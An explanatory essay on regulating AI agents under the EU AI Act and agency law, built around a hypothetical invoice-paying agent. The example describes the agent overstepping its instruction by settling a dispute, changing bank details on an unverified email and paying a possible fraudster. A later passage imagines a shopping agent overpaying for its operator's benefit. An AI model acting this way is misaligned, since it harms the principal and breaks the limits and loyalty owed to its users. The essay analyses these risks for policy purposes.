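# Regulating AI systems that interpret instructions and act on their own

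## How an AI agent differs from a program with fixed instructions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with limited human involvement. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find me a cheaper internet contract", and the agent works out which steps to take, uses other software to carry them out, and adjusts its plan based on the results. Conventional software, such as a payroll program or the software in a cash machine, follows steps and rules that its programmers fixed in advance. Most law on software dates from a time when nearly all software worked this way.

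Today's AI agents are recent. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) described early versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that clicked and typed in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. By the end of 2026, millions of people had an agent. Lawyers and regulators disagree over whether agents need their own rules or whether general AI rules, together with ordinary contract and liability law, already cover them well enough. Much of that disagreement comes from how agents work compared with programs that follow fixed instructions.

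### A script that pays invoices

Suppose a firm wants to pay its overdue supplier invoices. Conventionally, it would use a script, a short program that runs every night and follows a rule its programmer wrote. The script pays an invoice if the due date has passed, a manager has approved it, nobody has marked it as disputed, and the records show no earlier payment to that supplier under the same invoice number. It sends the money to the bank account in the firm's supplier file.

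Three invoices have problems. A timber merchant has billed the firm £8,000 for a delivery that arrived partly damaged, and the warehouse manager is contesting the bill. A haulier the firm owes £5,000 has apparently emailed to say its bank account has changed. A cleaning company has sent the same £1,200 bill twice, the second time with a new invoice number.

The script skips the timber merchant's invoice if someone in the office ticked the "disputed" box, and pays the full £8,000 if nobody did. It pays the haulier at the old account, because it has no access to email. It pays the cleaning company twice, because the two invoice numbers differ.

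All of these results are predictable, even the bad ones. Before the script goes into use, a tester can compare it with its specification (the written statement of what it should do), feed it a made-up duplicate and watch the second payment go out. The same inputs will produce the same payments every time. After a mistake, an engineer can find the faulty line of code or the unticked box, and usually the person responsible for it. Large programs are much harder to test and repair than a short script, and nobody tries every combination of inputs, but a person still wrote down the rules they follow.

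### The agent loop

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to produce more text. Most agents use a general-purpose AI model, which can do many distinct tasks and which developers can build into many systems. The model alone only produces text. To let it act, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software, which engineers call a harness, and connects it to tools, which are programs that search files, send email or move money.

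Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle that follows. In outline:

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to other software to do something. In practice this is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings, for example "make payment", a supplier and an amount.
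3. The harness runs the tool, collects the result and sends it back to the model.
4. The model produces its next tool call in the light of that result, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer that contains no tool call.

According to Anthropic, answering a question about which files are in a folder takes two or three passes through the loop, while a complicated programming job can chain dozens of tool calls. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The user may see only the first and last messages.

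### Which parts are probabilistic

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, while a probabilistic program's output depends partly on chance. An agent combines the two, and *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) puts the boundary between choosing an action and executing it. The language model makes the choice by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of text and normally drawing one according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same instruction can therefore diverge at any step, and then diverge further as each result affects the next choice. Execution is generally deterministic, because a bank's or a calendar's software accepts requests only in a fixed format. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar division, in which the model does the reasoning and the harness runs commands, collects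 outputs and manages permissions.

The deterministic part of an agent can enforce a firm limit, which is useful to a regulator. Developers who use Anthropic's software can write code that blocks a tool call before it runs. If the harness is set to refuse any payment above £2,000 without a manager's approval, it will do so whatever text the model produces, and a tester can check the rule as she would check a fixed script. Putting the same rule in the agent's instructions only makes compliance likely.

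Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that regulators have focused on how powerful the model is when they should look at the system around it. On their account, a leading model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, weaker model has a great deal once a developer runs it in a loop with permission to change a database. They locate an agent's autonomy in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), its permissions, the barriers that isolate the computer it runs on, and the code that directs the loop. The argument is persuasive, though the list mixes permissions, which strictly limit what an agent can do, with prompts, which only influence it.

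Randomness is the smaller part of the testing problem. Even if a developer sets the model to take the most probable continuation every time, nobody can say in advance what the agent will do with every email a supplier might send, because no programmer wrote rules for those emails. If the agent makes a bad payment, a good log will show each tool call and perhaps the text that preceded it, but an engineer who reads the log may well find no faulty line of code to correct.

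### "Clear the overdue invoices"

The firm now replaces its script with an agent that can open the accounts, read the company mailbox and make payments. This is an ordinary use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that extract data from invoices, check it against purchase orders, route the invoices for approval and trigger payment. An accounts clerk types "clear the overdue invoices" and leaves the agent to work while she is at lunch.

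The agent might find a message in the mailbox from the timber merchant offering a quarter off for the damaged goods. It might then pay £6,000 and reply that this settles the matter, although the warehouse manager had meant to reject the whole delivery. On another run it might pay the full £8,000, which also clears the invoice.

The agent might read the email about the haulier's new bank account, update the supplier file and pay. The firm does better than it would have with the script if the haulier has changed banks, but it has lost £5,000 if a fraudster wrote the email. On a more cautious run, the agent would ask for confirmation at the address already on file and leave the invoice unpaid for the day. The clerk would probably have wanted this, though it wasn't in the instruction.

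The agent compares the cleaning company's two bills, finds the same dates and hours on both, and pays only one. But an agent that can spot a disguised duplicate can also mistakenly treat two honest bills as one when they cover identical work in successive weeks.

### What changes for the law

Three features of the agent in this example bear on regulation.

The agent resolves ambiguity in its instructions as it runs. An ambiguous instruction leaves open something the system must settle before it can act, such as the goal, the means or the limits. "Clear" could mean pay, or it could mean get these off the overdue list by any reasonable route, including negotiating a discount or cancelling a duplicate. A programmer settled such questions for the script before the first night's run, even if some of them badly. The agent settles them during the run, and possibly no person checks its choices until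 a supplier complains.

An agent also acts, rather than only advising. Kolt's main distinction is that generative AI tools primarily produce content, whereas agents take actions in pursuit of open-ended goals. Nannini and colleagues treat the use of external tools as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. They also list changing things outside itself as a characteristic of an agent, which it does by sending emails, changing databases or executing transactions. If a chatbot had only recommended paying the haulier's new account, the clerk could have phoned the haulier before any money moved.

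An agent can also hand work to other agents. The invoice agent might leave the reading of bills to a specialised agent and raise the damaged timber with the merchant's agent. Hacker and Holweg expect such combinations to be normal, mostly because an agent with a narrow job is cheaper to build and test, and a firm can reuse it elsewhere. Delegation is common but not essential. Osmond and Jego criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, for reserving the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. They argue that a single model with tools and a goal already raises the main difficulties.

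### Personal agents on sale in late 2026

Consumer products already do things comparable to the invented invoice agent. On 2 December, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI was adding its personal agents, called Dots, to a $20-a-month subscription. Personal accounts had previously needed a plan starting at $100. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can watch an internet bill for price rises, check flat listings against a budget and, with permission, log in to websites with saved passwords.

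In the United States a Dot can also pay for things, but only after the user has approved the purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). OpenAI expects that users will eventually set limits on spending, category or time period and leave purchases within those limits entirely to the agent.

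Meta launched its rival product, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta (2026), Muse can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and it asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) reports that it had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November. A separate system called Sentinel stands between Muse and the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again.

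Meta describes Sentinel as an agent too. If Sentinel uses a language model for some of its judgments, it will share some of the unpredictability of the agent it checks, unlike a fixed spending limit.

### The people around an agent

Several people and firms are involved with an AI agent, and the law gives them different duties. The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI across the economy. "Principal" comes from the older law on people who act for others.

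| Role | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The firm that develops an AI system or model, or commissions one, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The company that trained the model, and the software company that built the agent on it |
| Deployer | The person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority | The firm with the overdue invoices |
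| User | The person who gives the agent its instruction | The accounts clerk |
| Principal | The person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts | The firm again, since the debts and the money are its own |

The provider's row lists two companies because, as Nannini and colleagues stress, the model's provider and the agent's provider may be different businesses with different obligations. One party can also fill several roles. OpenAI provides both the Dot and the model inside it. A subscriber who uses a Dot to look for a flat is its user and its principal, but not its deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

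Osmond and Jego argue that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a firm takes a model that anyone may download, builds its own loop around it and connects it to a live database. This seems overstated, because such a firm has developed an AI system and put it into service, which makes it both the system's provider and its deployer. The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a business that builds someone else's model into a system. A firm that buys a finished agent and then rewrites its prompt or widens its permissions is harder to classify.

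### Duties, liability and two questions about coverage

Some legal rules apply before anything has gone wrong. A legislator might require the provider of the invoice agent to test it, keep logs and build in a way to stop it, and a regulator could enforce those duties even if the agent paid every supplier the right sum. Liability rules determine who bears a loss after it has happened, as with the £5,000 that went to the fraudster. Kolt lists open problems with liability, including whether an agent's actions bind the user who instructed it and how responsibility for harm divides among users, developers and intermediaries.

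The two kinds of rule affect each other. The prospect of paying damages gives a provider a reason to test, and a provider's failure to run a compulsory test may help a victim prove fault. But a company that meets every duty that applies before harm occurs may still owe compensation.

Kolt adds that existing law already bears on agents. But a claim that the law "covers" agents may mean that its wording includes them or that its duties suit them, so people who seem to disagree about coverage are sometimes answering different questions. Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act does not define an agent, yet conclude that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system (roughly, a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs). Osmond and Jego also treat agents as falling within that definition, but they argue that the Act suits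 agents poorly. It relies on a purpose that the provider states in advance, while an agent generates its steps as it goes, which in their view makes all the intermediate steps unforeseeable to the developer.

The behavior of an agent that processes invoices is partly foreseeable. Its developer knows every tool the agent can call, and can foresee that it might pay the wrong account, though not on which invoice or why. A duty to list and restrict those tools would therefore suit the agent well, and Nannini and colleagues make an inventory of an agent's external actions the foundation of a provider's compliance work. No provider could show in advance what the agent will do with each invoice, so a duty to do that would suit a script with fixed instructions but not the agent.

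## Which software the law counts as artificial intelligence

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A program that is neither falls outside the Act, however much harm it could do. On the usual reading, the Act covers the invoice agent but not the invoice script, as it should. Software between the two is harder to classify.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the EU's AI Act, whose rules cover only banned practices, high-risk uses and a short list of cases that call for transparency. But a firm that wrongly assumes its software isn't AI risks large fines, which for banned practices go up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (February 2025).

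### Article 3(1), element by element

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The Commission's guidelines explain each element of the definition, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

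| Element | The Commission's reading | Invoice script | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces an output without a person controlling or exactly specifying it | Yes, it runs at night with nobody present | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | May learn while in use, but need not | No | Perhaps, if it remembers earlier runs |
| Objectives | Has goals, which the developer states or its behaviour implies | Yes, to pay approved bills on time | Yes |
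| Inference | Developers built it with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based techniques | No | Yes |
| Outputs | Generates predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, decisions to pay | Yes |
| Influence on an environment | Changes something physical or digital | Yes, money moves | Yes |

The script has every compulsory element except inference. The autonomy requirement excludes very little, because the Commission interprets it as ruling out only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs a person to type in the data still qualifies if it produces an answer by itself. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) compares this requirement to automation and notes that conventional software would also meet it.

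Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may" be adaptive but does not have to be. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's accumulated memory and its adjustment to feedback as adaptiveness, while the Commission refers to self-learning. The difference has little effect on which systems count as AI, since a system that never learns after release can still qualify.

The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. In the Commission's example, an office assistant's objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. Objectives can be implicit and arise from training data, so a provider can't escape the definition by showing that it never wrote a goal into its agent.

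### Inference and rules that people write

The Commission calls inference an indispensable condition. Engineers usually use the word for running a trained model to get an answer, but the Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as also covering the way developers built the system. One of its examples is a spam filter. People label emails as spam or not spam, a learning program finds patterns that separate the two groups, and the finished filter applies those patterns to new mail.

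Such a filter can be as predictable as the invoice script, classifying the same email the same way every time. It is still an AI system because its rules came from data rather than from a person. The legal definition therefore does not depend on the randomness that makes agents hard to test.

Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which describes the invoice script almost perfectly. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret it.) But the same recital lists machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as techniques that enable inference. In the latter, experts write down facts and rules, and the software reasons from them. Since people define those rules too, Data Protection Report objected that the recital contradicts itself.

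### The Commission's excluded examples

Two members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn, had asked the Commission in November 2024 how an AI system differs from simple statistical procedures. The answer they eventually received left many questions open, according to Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025). The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and issued the final text that July. They describe four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition:

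- Systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, such as a program that predicts satellite traffic in order to share out bandwidth. The Commission accepts that these can infer, but finds that they don't go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of established use as a sign of this.
- Basic data processing, such as spreadsheets, database filters and sales dashboards, because these involve no learning, reasoning or modelling.
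- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer quickly. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position with a formula, without having learned from data.
- Simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The Commission concedes that some of these technically use machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule would perform as well.

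Critics saw no consistent logic in the list, and they were largely right. Data Protection Report observed that the Commission excludes the chess program partly for being rule-based, yet includes other rule-based systems. The chess program also works by searching through moves, and the guidelines name "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. The Commission's general reason for the exclusions is that the excluded systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously, but it treats adaptiveness as optional for other systems.

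In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected that a technique's age is irrelevant to whether it infers, and found performance an equally strange criterion. According to recital 12, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and the ICCL argued that any one of the three is enough for inference.

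The most consequential disagreement is over logistic regression, a standard statistical method that can estimate a borrower's chance of default from income and past debts. The Commission mentions it among the traditional methods in the first group. Data Protection Report said this might exclude much credit scoring and insurance underwriting from the Act, while the ICCL concluded that regression falls outside the Act only when it is used to speed up a calculation, and is covered when it helps decide who receives public benefits. The ICCL's reading better fits the Commission's sentence, which excludes systems that accelerate such methods. It also fits the Act's aims, because being refused benefits harms an applicant just as much when the method is old.

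*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* works out how the law would have to separate AI from other software if the Commission did mean to exclude regression models. Software could then fall outside the definition of AI when a person has fully specified its structure in advance and data only determine the numbers in it. Unlike the Commission's remarks on age and performance, this test is at least about how software works.

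The dispute over the definition hardly matters for agents built on large language models, which are products of machine learning on any reading. Other firms may find it easier to avoid the question. Data Protection Report advised them to ask first whether the Act regulates their intended use, and only then whether the tool is an AI system.

### Whether an agent's action is an "output"

A separate doubt concerns the final elements of the definition. In September 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would apply to agents and whether it planned a dedicated strategy. He cited risks from autonomous operation, interaction between systems and misuse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, shared what she called "preliminary observations". Lagodinsky pressed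 for a clearer position, warning that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

The text partly supports this worry. Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not actions. It also treats influence on an environment as an effect of outputs. On a strict reading, the invoice agent's output would be its choice to pay the haulier, and the payment would be a consequence.

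Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, gives three reasons for treating actions as outputs. First, an action such as a purchase can count as a decision that influences an environment. Second, the words "such as" leave the list of outputs open, so anything the system infers how to generate, including an action, may be an output. Third, many of an agent's online actions take the form of text, which is content. Chan concedes that the second argument is very broad, since even the probabilities a model computes before choosing its next fragment of text would count as outputs.

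The first argument is the strongest, and the European Commission's guidelines support it. The Commission describes a decision as a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention. It adds that a recommendation becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. The third argument needs more care, because the text is the tool call, and a bank's software makes the payment.

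An agent can be an AI system even if its actions don't count as outputs, because a tool call that names a supplier and an amount is already an output that can influence a bank account. Whether actions are outputs matters more for duties that apply to outputs. Chan was writing about Article 50, which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark their outputs as artificial. If that duty extends to actions, an agent's online purchases, as well as any emails it writes, would need a machine-readable label.

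Virkkunen was more definite in April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported her saying that the Act covers agents, mainly under its rules on general-purpose AI systems and its transparency rules for generative AI. In its undated FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission states that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", but cautions that its views on agents "are only preliminary at this stage". The FAQ does not discuss whether an action is an output.

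Few lawyers outside the Commission now seem to doubt that the legal definition of AI covers agents. The law firm Bristows says in its *Spotlight on agentic AI* that the definition will almost always apply, and that agents influence their environment by using tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes, slightly more cautiously, that most agents qualify. Some caution is sensible while "agent" has no legal meaning, because a vendor can call a fixed script an agent.

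### The model and the system around it

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models inside most agents. Under recital 97, a model on its own is not an AI system, but it becomes part of one when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface.

The European Commission relies on this recital in its FAQ. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. In the invoice example, the model is the language model, and the system is that model plus the harness, the standing instructions, the connections to the mailbox and the bank, and the screen where the clerk types.

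Nannini and colleagues therefore describe an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects. The company that trained the model has duties under one chapter of the Act, such as documenting the model for businesses that build on it. It has extra duties to manage risk if the model is designated as having systemic risk, and the Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that designation. The agent's provider has duties under other chapters, and the heaviest apply only if the agent is high-risk.

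Neither part requires the other. A company may offer a model to developers without building a system around it, and a warehouse robot may choose its routes with a small model that can do nothing else. The robot's software is an AI system, but the Act has no separate rules for a narrow model inside it.

A third term, "general-purpose AI system", means an AI system that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. Virkkunen's remark that agents are mainly systems of this kind fits a personal assistant such as OpenAI's Dot. It fits the invoice agent less well, because that agent uses a general-purpose model but has only one job.

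Counting AI systems can be harder than recognising them. If the invoice agent has a specialised agent read the bills, the firm may have one AI system or two. Bristows suggests that this depends on whether the second agent is marketed independently or works only as an internal component. According to a guide published by Legal 500, an agent is often a distinct AI system, but this should also be decided case by case.

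### Four hard cases

A trading program might buy a share when its average price over the past 50 days rises above its average over the past 200, and sell when it falls below. Although the program places orders unsupervised and could lose a great deal of money, it is outside the AI Act because a person chose both averages and the rule. If the firm instead had software search ten years of prices for the two averaging periods that would have earned the most, the data would determine the periods, but a person would still have fixed the form of the rule. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* draws a line that might leave this version outside the Act, but the ICCL's view that any learning or modelling is enough would bring it in. The Act clearly covers a neural network that the firm trains to trade by trial and error.

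All three programs might place the same order on the same morning. The definition depends on where a program's rules came from, not on how the program can affect a market. Financial regulators have separate controls for automated trading.

Expert systems are harder to classify. In a medical expert system, doctors write several hundred rules linking symptoms, test results and diseases, and a component called an inference engine chains the rules together to reach a diagnosis. The European Commission's guidelines give early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The best way to reconcile the guidelines with recital 12 is probably to look at the inference engine. The doctors wrote every rule, but nobody wrote down the conclusion for each combination of symptoms, so the engine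 has to derive it. On that view, the diagnostic system counts as AI.

The distinction is thin, though. A programmer could rewrite the invoice script's conditions as facts and rules for an inference engine, and the script would make the same payments. It would be odd if that change brought the script within the Act.

The third case is a fixed script that an AI wrote. A manager asks a coding agent for a program that pays approved invoices, and the agent produces the same nightly script that a human programmer would have written. Read literally, recital 12 does not exclude this script, because people did not "solely" define its rules. But to count as AI, the script must also infer, and it only checks four conditions and sends money.

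A script written by a coding agent is better left outside the definition of AI, although the agent itself is an AI system. Recital 12 aims to separate AI from simpler traditional software, and a short script remains traditional software whoever wrote it. An engineer can read it, test it against its specification and correct a line. A lawyer could argue the opposite from the Commission's emphasis on the building phase. A spam filter counts as AI because a learning program derived its rules before anyone used it, and the coding agent also derived the script's rules before anyone used the script. This argument has some merit, but accepting it would give two identical scripts different legal status depending on who wrote them, and firms would have to record which parts of their ordinary software came from an AI.

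The last case is an agent that can perform only five operations. The harness lets the invoice agent read a bill, compare it with the purchase order, pay it, hold it or ask a manager, and blocks everything else. The agent is an AI system because its language model reads each bill and chooses among the five operations using patterns it learned from data. Recital 12's exclusion doesn't apply, because people have defined the operations but not when the agent should perform each one.

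The agent would still be an AI system if a manager had to approve every payment, because Article 3(1) allows for varying levels of autonomy and a recommendation is also an output. Limits on the agent reduce what it can get wrong, which is a good reason for a provider to impose them, but they don't affect whether the Act applies.

### Two American definitions

Definitions outside the EU often contain similar elements. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds references to autonomy in the definitions in South Korea's AI law, a Chinese national standard and the work of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which organises federal research, defines AI differently, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

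That formula doesn't mention autonomy, and it requires people to have set the objectives, whereas the EU definition also accepts implicit ones. The invoice script arguably fits the opening words, since people chose its purpose and it makes decisions to pay. The next sentence of the American definition probably excludes it by describing AI systems as forming models of their surroundings through automated analysis and using those models to work out options. An agent that developed an aim nobody gave it would fit the European wording more easily than the American.

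US copyright law uses a much older concept, the computer program, which it defines as a set of statements or instructions for use, directly or indirectly, in a computer to bring about a certain result. The agent's harness is a program in this sense. So is the invoice script, whether a person or an AI wrote it, although who can own the copyright is a separate question. The language model fits this definition less well, because its learned content is billions of numbers that nobody wrote as instructions.

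The clerk's request to "clear the overdue invoices" comes close to meeting the copyright definition of a computer program, because it is an instruction she uses in a computer to bring about a result. But the script's text determines which bills it will pay, while her request leaves that decision to the agent.

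## How an ambiguous instruction is resolved, and by whom

An instruction in ordinary language rarely settles every decision needed to carry it out. The accounts clerk's "clear the overdue invoices" leaves six things undecided.

| Left open | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Whether "clear" means pay the bills or get them off the overdue list by any fair route |
| Object | Which bills count as overdue, and whether a contested one belongs among them |
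| Means | Whether to pay in full, negotiate a discount or cancel a duplicate |
| Limits | Whether the agent may change a supplier's bank details or settle a dispute |
| Priorities | Whom to pay first if the bills come to £14,200 and the account holds £9,000 |
| When to stop | Whether to finish with today's list or carry on as more bills fall due |

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wording that has several reasonable readings from information that is missing. "Clear" has several readings, whereas the clerk said nothing about bank details. An omission is harder to notice because no word in the instruction points to it.

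### Programmers have to interpret requests too

A fair objection is that conventional software also starts from vague requests. Somebody at the firm once asked for a program that would pay bills on time and never pay one twice, and the programmer had to decide what counted as paying twice. Researchers studied ambiguous requirements before coding agents existed, and *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026), a paper on clarifying requirements for such agents, cites some of that work.

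The programmer guessed wrong, as the cleaning company's second payment showed. But she made that guess before release, in a line of code that a colleague could review, and it stayed in force until somebody changed the code. Desai and Riedl (2026) add in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the possible responses of older software are finite and could in principle be listed, even if the list is too long to test. They don't think such a list could be made for an agent built on a language model.

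The agent decides what "clear" means while it is working, and may decide differently the next day. Huang and colleagues ran each agent three times on each incomplete instruction. Agents using DeepSeek's V4 Flash model succeeded at least once on 39.9% of the instructions but all three times on only 11.0%, so a manager who saw one run succeed would have learned little about whether the next one would.

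Deciding late has an advantage, though, because the agent can read the timber merchant's email, while the programmer could not have known that any timber would arrive damaged. A law that required every question of meaning to be settled before release would make the agent work like a script again. The firm would lose the ability to handle unforeseen cases, which is presumably why it bought an agent.

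### Actual and implied authority

Agency law, the law on one person acting for another, already has rules for loosely worded instructions given to people. In the United States, the usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that courts often cite. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees. The agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that she wants him to do it.

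Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook, an agent's actual authority covers what the principal states or implies, as well as steps "necessary or incidental" to her aims, provided the agent interprets those aims reasonably. The casebook gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic needs no specific authorisation to pick up a half-inch socket, but the request would hardly cover opening a laboratory to develop new brakes. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports that a US appeals court cited the same section that year when it considered whether homeowners were bound by terms printed on packages of shingles that their roofers had ordered and opened.

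Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use the example of an agent told to send a document by overnight mail. The principal has not named a carrier, so the agent may choose one. If the principal also sets a $100 limit and requires delivery by 10 a.m., the agent can probably pay UPS $95 rather than the Postal Service $75, given recent problems with the mail. An agent who spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50.

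Suppose a human bookkeeper had received the clerk's instruction. She would have implied authority to hold back the cleaning company's duplicate bill, since firms don't want to pay a bill twice. She probably would not have implied authority to accept the timber merchant's discount in full settlement, because that gives up the firm's right to reject the delivery, which is not a normal part of paying bills. An unconfirmed email would also be weak grounds for believing the firm wanted £5,000 sent to a new account.

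The reasonableness test sometimes imposes a duty to ask. If the bookkeeper notices that "clear" has two readings with very different results, and the manager is at the next desk, she cannot easily defend picking one without asking. Her choice is easier to defend if the manager is on a flight and the supplier will stop deliveries that night. The more doubtful her reading is and the more money it puts at risk, the harder she must try to get an answer.

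Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty, which covers much that nobody would think to put in an instruction. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not keep the difference, even though no instruction forbids it. Disclosure protects the other party to the deal. If the agent has authority and reveals whom he represents, the contract is between the seller and the principal. A seller who never learned that there was a principal can hold the agent to the contract.

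### How far the comparison with alignment goes

Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make an AI system act consistently with human values where its stated objective is incomplete. Both address the problem that nobody can list every acceptable act in advance. Developers mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which, according to Riedl and Desai, also makes the models better at inferring what a user left out. They accept that the right inference can depend on circumstances. An agent buying groceries might reasonably assume that its user wants the lowest price, but after a bird flu outbreak it must weigh the cost of eggs against going without them. One real shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen, including fees.

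The comparison shows that guessing well is part of an agent's job, but it is less useful for deciding what the agent should guess. A bookkeeper's implied authority comes from what her employer has told her and how the firm does business, while alignment training gives a model general tendencies that it applies for every customer. A helpful, honest and harmless model could still accept the timber merchant's offer, because the warehouse manager has told nobody that he means to reject the whole delivery.

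The bookkeeper knows she may have to pay for exceeding her authority, which gives her a reason to check. Riedl and Desai stress that software faces no such penalty, so any financial pressure has to fall on a person or a company. The Restatement's definition also requires an agent to agree to serve someone, which software does not do. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, but a court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instruction and emails. That seems workable if somebody kept a record of what the system had read.

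Current practice departs furthest from agency law on loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because the company running the agent has a deal with that seller. The user set a $500 limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's, which could allow such an arrangement.

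Riedl and Desai want developers to add loyalty and disclosure to their training goals. Their example for disclosure is bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. The restaurant might welcome an agent acting for a real diner, but it can't tell that agent from a reseller's bot unless the agent reveals whom it represents.

In their later article, Desai and Riedl advise against applying agency law to software directly. They treat it instead as a list of harms to avoid through engineering. Online shops already make every buyer log in and prove ability to pay, through fixed interfaces that accept only certain requests. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the penalties that discipline a human agent. This is convincing for an agent that tries to spend beyond a card's limit, but the controls do little to stop one that misreads an instruction and spends within it. The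 bank would receive the £5,000 payment to a fraudster as a correctly formed request from a customer with enough money in the account.

### Experiments on asking and guessing

Several research teams have measured whether AI agents ask for missing information or go ahead without it. Most of the experiments involve programming, where a computer can check the result.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took 500 real requests to fix open-source software and had OpenAI's GPT-4o shorten each one to remove important details. They then gave coding agents either the full or the shortened request at random. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user, who knew the full version and could answer questions. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened requests. When told that asking was critical to success, it failed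 to ask about 18% of them and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full requests. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording, while Llama 3.1, also told that asking was critical, asked about 93% of the full requests.

When the researchers required agents to ask questions, the agents solved up to 74% more of the shortened requests than they did without asking. The models tested are now old, and the shortened requests left out more technical detail than real users' vague requests usually do. The exact rates matter less than the pattern, which newer studies also find.

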